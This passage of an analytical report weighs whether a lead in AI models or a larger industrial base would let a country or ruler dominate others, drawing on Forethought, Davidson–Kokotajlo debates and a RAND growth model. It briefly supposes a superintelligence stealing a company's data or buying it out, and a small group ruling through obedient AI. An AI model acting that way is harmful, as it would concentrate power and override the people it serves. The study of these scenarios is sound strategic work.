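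There is a reasonable case against giving companies this power. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials answerable to voters must decide how to fight wars, and that a supplier's ability to withhold a critical technology is dangerous even if the supplier intends no harm. The risk is real, because a chief executive who could veto a country's defences would hold a lot of unelected power. But according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former national security officials told the court that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban.

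The September ruling affects the risk of coups, though neither side intended that. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, in place of soldiers who would have refused them. The appeals court accepted that a model trained to refuse can be a security risk. The two positions are compatible in principle, because a coup is not a lawful use. But a model has to judge what is lawful when it gets an order, and a department that wants certainty will prefer a model that leaves that judgment to its users.

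### Can weaker actors still resist?

Cheap drones and nuclear weapons both help weaker countries resist, so a lead in automated weapons may not bring dominance. Ukraine's drones have killed or wounded large numbers of soldiers from a larger army as it tried to advance. Cheap weapons are better for defending ground than for taking it.

Two things weaken the argument. First, Ukraine relied partly on outside resources. Its drones use many Chinese parts, and the European Union paid it €1.2 billion in a single instalment in October 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent. A country without this help would run out of resources sooner. Second, the stronger side can copy the idea. Russia began the war with few drones and now launches hundreds in a day.

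Nuclear weapons set a firmer limit between countries. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy nearly every warhead before any was launched. If the rival had 100 warheads and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per warhead it would be about 90%, leaving a one in ten chance of losing at least one city. Few leaders would accept those odds, and some would doubt the estimate.

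This calculation assumes that each warhead survives or fails independently. AI could undermine that assumption by finding submarines that nobody can find today, or by attacking the command system that all the warheads share, where one flaw might disable a whole arsenal at once. Nobody outside a few governments knows how likely this is. A country that feared such a failure could give local commanders authority to fire, which would make an accidental war more likely.

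Nuclear weapons also protect only the nine states that have them and the allies those states are willing to defend. They don't stop a rival from growing much richer. They are almost useless against dominance inside a country, because citizens can't threaten to destroy the capital with them and a government wouldn't use them on its own cities to resist a coup.

Citizens might still have drones. In Myanmar, resistance groups used home-made and commercial ones to help capture towns and army bases after the 2021 coup. The army then acquired more drones and jammers, many of them from China, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. The resistance had done well while it was ahead in drones, but the army controlled the state and could buy more equipment.

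## When an industrial base outweighs a lead in AI models

Myanmar's resistance was ahead of the army in drones until the army bought more of them. Similarly, a country with the best AI might be the first to build capable robots, yet fall behind a rival with more factories to build them in.

### How long a head start has to be

Suppose the leader begins its build-out with one unit of robots and factories and doubles them every *T* years. Its rival has *R* times as much industry, begins *L* years later and doubles at the same speed. By then the leader has doubled its stock *L*/*T* times, so it is ahead only if

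```
2^(L/T) > R,   which means   L > T × log2(R)
```

The term log2(*R*) is the number of doublings needed to grow *R*-fold. It is 1 for a rival twice as large and about 1.6 for one three times as large. The break-even rule is this report's own arithmetic, not a published result. The table shows the head start the leader needs.

| Both sides double every | Rival's base is twice as large | Rival's base is three times as large |
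|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 7.9 years |

The more slowly industrial capacity doubles, the more a larger base matters compared with an earlier start. A one-year head start multiplies the leader's capacity by 16 if it doubles every three months, but adds only 15% if it doubles every five years.

For the United States and China, *R* depends on whether one measures manufacturing output or robot installations. China's manufacturing is about 1.65 times as large by value, so if robots doubled every year, the United States would need a head start of about nine months to offset it. But Chinese factories installed nine times as many robots in 2025. If that is the better guide to who can build robots, the United States would need a head start of more than three years. Adding Japan and Germany to the American side almost closes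 the gap in manufacturing by value, but China would still be installing 3.5 times as many robots.

A six-month lead would therefore outweigh China's industrial base only if robots doubled in less than about eight months by the first measure, or two months by the second. Most estimates of the first doubling time are around a year or longer.

The rule is only a starting point because *L* is a head start in building robots, which can differ from the model lead. Suppose the leader's model is six months ahead, but the rival needs nine months less to turn a good model into reliable robots because more of its factories already use robots and supply training data. Then the rival starts building first.

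*R* should also compare what each side invests in the build-out, not what it owns. If a country has half its rival's industry but invests three times the share of its output, it invests more than the rival.

Growth may also speed up as robots get cheaper, as Forethought expects. Suppose one side starts a year before a rival with twice its industry, and both double annually. Under the rule, they tie exactly. But if each side's doubling time halves after every three doublings, the early starter has twice as much industry as its rival four years after it starts, and four times as much after five. This assumes that each side learns only from what it has built since it started. If older experience counts too, the rival is already further along the learning curve and may pull ahead instead.

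The rule shows who is ahead in the long run, but the other side can be ahead early on. Suppose both sides build their automated sectors from nothing, each investing in proportion to its industry. If the sectors double every year and the AI leader starts a year before a rival with three times its industrial base, the leader is ahead for its first two years and behind from then on. Two years might be long enough to win a war or extract a treaty, so a leader that expects its rival to overtake it has a reason to act early.

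### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

An actor with a large enough economic lead might achieve dominance without a war. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster than the others. He calls the essay speculative and sets aside military intervention.

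His main argument is that growth would become superexponential once AI and robots can do all work, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. Countries could then invest their output in more labour, which would produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation

```
Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)
```

where *Y0* is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. A bigger economy grows faster at every moment. Suppose one country starts 1.5 times as large as another. Halfway to the date at which the equation gives it infinite output, it is twice as large. At 90% of the way it is six times as large, and at 99% it is 51 times as large. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, it would stay 1.5 times as large forever.

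Davidson then weakens the argument by adding trade. If other countries trade with each other, they grow as one economy, so the leader has to outgrow all of them together. It therefore needs more than half of world output at the start. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks it could pass half because of its AI lead, and notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the industrial revolution. He says a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. That figure is right only if the factor of eight applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter is more than the whole world produces. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

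No country makes everything it needs, so breaking off trade would reduce output. Davidson supposes that every country's output would fall to a third of its previous level. In that case, a country that produced over half of world output before the break would still do so afterwards, and it would soon recover the loss if it grew fast enough. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

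His calculations use GDP, which counts haircuts and legal advice along with machine tools. A country could produce more than half of world output because of its AI services while most of the world's factories were abroad. It would then be less able to manage without other countries than its share of output suggests.

Members of a bloc that outgrew the rest might also fear being left behind. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could stop its regions from splitting off.

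Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, and the break-even rule shows why he doubts it. He imagines a firm with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The firm has nine months before another company matches its AI. To catch up in that time, its capital would have to double almost nine times, or about once a month, while Davidson estimates about one doubling a year just after AGI. Although he would still bet against the firm, he later decided that this comparison understated its chances, because its robots would need to double that quickly only after AI had finished improving itself, when the firm would have a much better AI to design them.

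### How quickly rivals could copy the leader

Davidson finds one objection to his argument, based on diffusion, fairly convincing. Diffusion is the spread of a technology by sale, copying, theft or independent invention. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can copy it, for example by buying a robot and taking it apart. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt methods that already existed.

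He also gives a reason to expect most manufacturing after AGI to be outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead. Cheap AI thinking is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore earn the most by selling their services abroad. In his example, an American AI instructs workers in a German factory, who build the first advanced robots. Those robots build the next generation, which also starts out in Germany.

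If several AI companies compete for the work, the German firm may keep most of the profit. If there is only one AI supplier, it could take most of the profit, but the German government could still tax the factory's output.

Washington could forbid such sales, but that would cost American companies much revenue and might drive their customers to Chinese AI firms. Davidson concludes that one country could outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop diffusion. He thinks one likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries. It could also happen after a coup, if a small group controlled the economy through obedient AI.

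Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, disagreed in the comments under the LessWrong version, titled *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argues that people copy at human speed. If the leader progresses at 100 times the normal rate, a six-month lead is worth about 50 years of ordinary progress, and foreign engineers who take months to understand a product will have copied something obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because no humans would know the important secrets.

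Davidson replied that copying would speed up too, because the other countries would have AI. The two then found that they were imagining different scenarios. Kokotajlo assumed that one country would have superintelligence, an AI far better than people at everything, while nobody else came close. Davidson granted that Germany, using a Chinese model six months behind, would probably be too slow. But he expects AI progress to slow at some point, after which the others catch up in software. If the industrial explosion still has years to run, they can then catch up in industry as well. To prevent this, the leader would need more than half of the world's useful physical capital within about six months of the slowdown.

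Kokotajlo thinks the two explosions will overlap, so that the leader is far ahead in industry before anyone matches its AI. He puts the chance that a superintelligence could develop something like nanotechnology within three months at between 5% and 50%. No one has evidence about superintelligence that would settle this. But if the robotics lag lasts years, as seems likely for repair and fine assembly, Davidson's picture is more accurate.

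They also disagree about whether existing companies could resist the leader. Davidson suggests that ASML could refuse a bad offer from the leader, wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo answers that a superintelligence could buy the firm, hire away its staff, pay its suppliers more or steal its data. Davidson doubts that theft would work, since much of the firm's knowledge is offline or in its employees' heads, and he thinks rebuilding its work from its suppliers' parts would take months. ASML's refusal would only delay a leader, but the delay would use up much of a six-month lead.

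In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses historical evidence to argue that a country's rise depends more on how widely its firms adopt technologies useful in many industries, such as machine tools, electricity and computers, than on whether it dominates the newest industry. The common view puts more weight on dominating the newest industry. Widespread adoption takes decades and depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant inventors.

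Before the First World War, Germany led the world in chemicals and made most of its synthetic dyes. But the United States grew faster because its firms used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and its colleges trained many mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan took over much of the world market for memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It didn't, and Ding argues this was because American firms outside the computer industry made better use of computers.

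If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter much less than the number of firms that can use a good one. That would favour countries with a broad industrial base, but not necessarily China. Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies through its economy than at inventing them. Industrial robots look like an exception, because China installs so many.

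The theory may also fit AI badly. Earlier technologies spread slowly partly because training engineers took time, and an AI that does engineering could remove that delay. Firms would still need construction crews and new machines to rebuild their plants.

### RAND's model of a lead that widens

Davidson and Kokotajlo argued about particular cases, while Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, used equations to model more generally whether a lead in AGI closes or widens. A lead that keeps widening is a decisive economic advantage, but this does not imply that the leader could conquer anyone.

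Sytsma tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following one in four things:

- **Technology** (*x*) is how good each bloc's AI is.
- **Deployment** (*z*) is how widely each bloc uses it.
- **Hardware** (*h*) is the chips, data centres and energy available to run it.
- **Capital** is all the other equipment and buildings in the economy.

Together these determine the income gap, *y*. Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means equality. Leaving out the temporary boost that the leader gets during its head start, the first three gaps change each year by

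```
change in x = a × x + β × min(z, h)
change in z = ρ × x + b × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)
change in h = μ × y + c × h
```

The numbers *a*, *b* and *c* are the rates at which each gap would change on its own. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower copies or builds. At −0.2, for example, it halves in about three and a half years. The other numbers link the gaps. β is how much AI improves through use, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how much extra income turns into extra hardware. The last term in the second line slows deployment when it gets ahead of the hardware, and τ sets how strongly.

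For the values Sytsma uses, a lead always widens if *a* is positive, meaning that better AI speeds up the improvement of AI (an intelligence explosion). Without an intelligence explosion, a lead can still widen if hardware is plentiful and β × ρ is greater than *a* × *b*, because use improves the AI and better AI spreads further. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. If *a* and *b* are both −0.2, β × ρ only has to exceed 0.04, so values just above 0.2 for both β and ρ are enough.

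The remaining way matters most for physical industry. When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy as much AI as it would like, which slows it down. But if its extra income buys hardware faster than the follower can, the shortage becomes a moat. The gap widens when

```
β × μ > a × (c + μ)
```

With *a* and *c* at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, the right side is 0.015. If β is 0.5, the left side is 0.025 and the lead widens, but if β is 0.2, the lead closes.

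Sytsma sorts the possibilities into four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how fast investors respond to a productivity gap.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital responds quickly | The lead widens or closes depending on the loop between technology and use | It depends on whether extra income loosens the limit fast enough |
| Capital responds slowly | The same loop decides, but the income gap opens more slowly | Income, hardware, use and technology reinforce each other with a delay |

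He then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and half the runs had fast capital and half slow. For each run he drew the uncertain numbers at random from wide ranges. The lead closed in about 21% of runs and grew to a 100-fold income gap in about 51%. In the rest it was still widening after 20 years, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average.

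A longer head start made the gap more extreme but barely changed how often the lead closed. With fast capital, 46% of runs reached a 100-fold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. Slow capital delayed the extreme gaps but rarely prevented a lead from widening.

The table below groups the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap by cause. The last column shows how many would have stayed below that gap if the follower had begun strong measures, such as chip controls and limits on building data centres, when the leader was five times richer.

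| What widened the gap | Runs | Share | Prevented by strong measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | 1,942 | 96% | 12% |
| Income reinvested in hardware | 80 | 4% | 93%, counted together with the flywheel |
| Development flywheel | 2 | under 1% | see above |

Gaps caused by an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach 100-fold, and gaps with other causes took longer. A follower facing a hardware moat would therefore have more time to respond and a better chance of success.

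These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the parameter ranges, which Sytsma says are partly speculative. Sytsma drew *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five of every eight runs, and all of those runs diverged. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely should lower the percentages a lot. Sytsma presents the results as a map of what could happen. The conditions for widening are more useful than the percentages, because they hold however likely each scenario is.

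The equations also leave out the robotics lag, because Sytsma assumes that AGI substitutes perfectly for human labour, including manual labour. His appendix relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage remains possible, but it considers only cases in which AI and people are fairly good substitutes. Under the same formula, extra AI adds almost nothing once there is a lot of it if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, as the studies behind the weak-link argument suggest. With 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, a 1% increase in AI labour raises effective labour by 0.01%. A lead in AI use would then do little for income until robots could take over the physical work.

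Sytsma also did not simulate a better model competing against a bigger industrial base. His leader starts ahead in technology, use and hardware all at once. But his equations can describe that contest. In the moat example above, with β at 0.5, a leader facing a follower with twice its hardware keeps its advantage only if its technology is about 13 times better. The longest and largest head start in Sytsma's simulations makes it about seven times better. The figure of 13 depends on the values assumed, and the hardware here is computing power and energy, not robots. Still, the loop that protects a leader with more hardware also helps a follower with more hardware.

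### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

The size of a base matters less if its owner cannot or will not expand it. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. Such a state can approve a power line without 17 years of hearings, move people off a site and keep consumption low to pay for factories. China invests about 40% of its GDP, roughly twice the American share. By the break-even rule, investing twice the share is worth one extra doubling, the same as having a base twice as large.

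LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) points out that the first countries to industrialise were liberal ones, and credits property rights and freedom of contract with enabling their growth. But an IMF (2025) article notes that the Soviet Union and China both grew fast for decades without secure private property. Both claims could be true, because Britain was inventing its industry, while the Soviet Union and China were mostly adopting methods that others had worked out. An authoritarian state with many factories and a slightly worse model would also be mostly adopting existing methods, and state direction has worked best in that situation.

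But the Soviet Union also shows where that approach fails. By the mid-1970s it made more steel than the United States, but it still fell behind because it was slow to adopt computers. A government that orders millions of robots of the wrong type will waste more than competing firms that each try something different.

AI might help a planner with some of this. A reader of the Forethought conversation argues that a very capable AI could work out what it costs to make a chair, which we now learn from market prices, but that it would have much more trouble learning what people want or what they would accept in exchange for their work, because we learn that from the choices people make at market prices. The problem is smaller in an arms build-up, where the government is the main customer and knows roughly what it wants.

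Democracies can also build quickly when they feel threatened. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. The government paid for many of the plants and rationed steel and rubber, but private firms ran production and elections were held on time. Authoritarian states probably do have an advantage in the first few years, before a democracy has decided that it faces an emergency, because permits and public objections cause the most delay then. If robots doubled every year, a country that started four years late would be sixteenfold behind, a far larger gap than China's current lead in manufacturing by value.

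### When the model, the base or neither is decisive

A lead in models could bring dominance over other countries if all of these conditions hold:

- The leader's head start in building robots is longer than *T* × log2(*R*), with *R* counting allies on both sides. Against a base twice as large, a six-month lead is enough only if robots double in less than six months.
- No rival buys, steals or develops comparable AI before the leader has more than half of the world's useful physical capital.
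- The leader's government can stop its own companies from selling their best AI and robots abroad.
- The owners of machines that nobody else can make, such as ASML's, cooperate or give way within months.

A larger industrial base is likely to outweigh the lead under these conditions:

- The best models are only months apart, and robots double every year or more slowly.
- The base includes the scarce inputs, such as motors, magnets, electricity and enough chips. Steel alone is not enough.
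- Its owners invest at least as large a share of output as the leader does, and begin as soon as the robots work.
- The rival's own AI, or one that it can download or buy, is good enough to run the robots.

It takes only one of the following for neither side to become dominant:

- Each side controls something that the other cannot replace in time. American chip controls and Chinese magnet controls already work this way.
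- Allies even out the two bases, and the technology spreads to both.
- An essential task still needs people, so that growth stays slow and a model lead of a few months expires before it matters.
- Both sides have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike.

The last condition can hold no matter how unequal the economies become. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace made this point in an exchange that Davidson posted in the LessWrong comments. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either of them. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead would probably gain the technology to disarm its rivals eventually, a claim he called speculative.

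The comparison is different within a country because the government already controls the industrial base. A private developer would have to build a larger one before officials noticed, and the $400 trillion example shows how much it would have to build. A ruler who controls the government and has a good enough model faces no rival industrial base, so none of the conditions that protect other countries would protect that ruler's own citizens.
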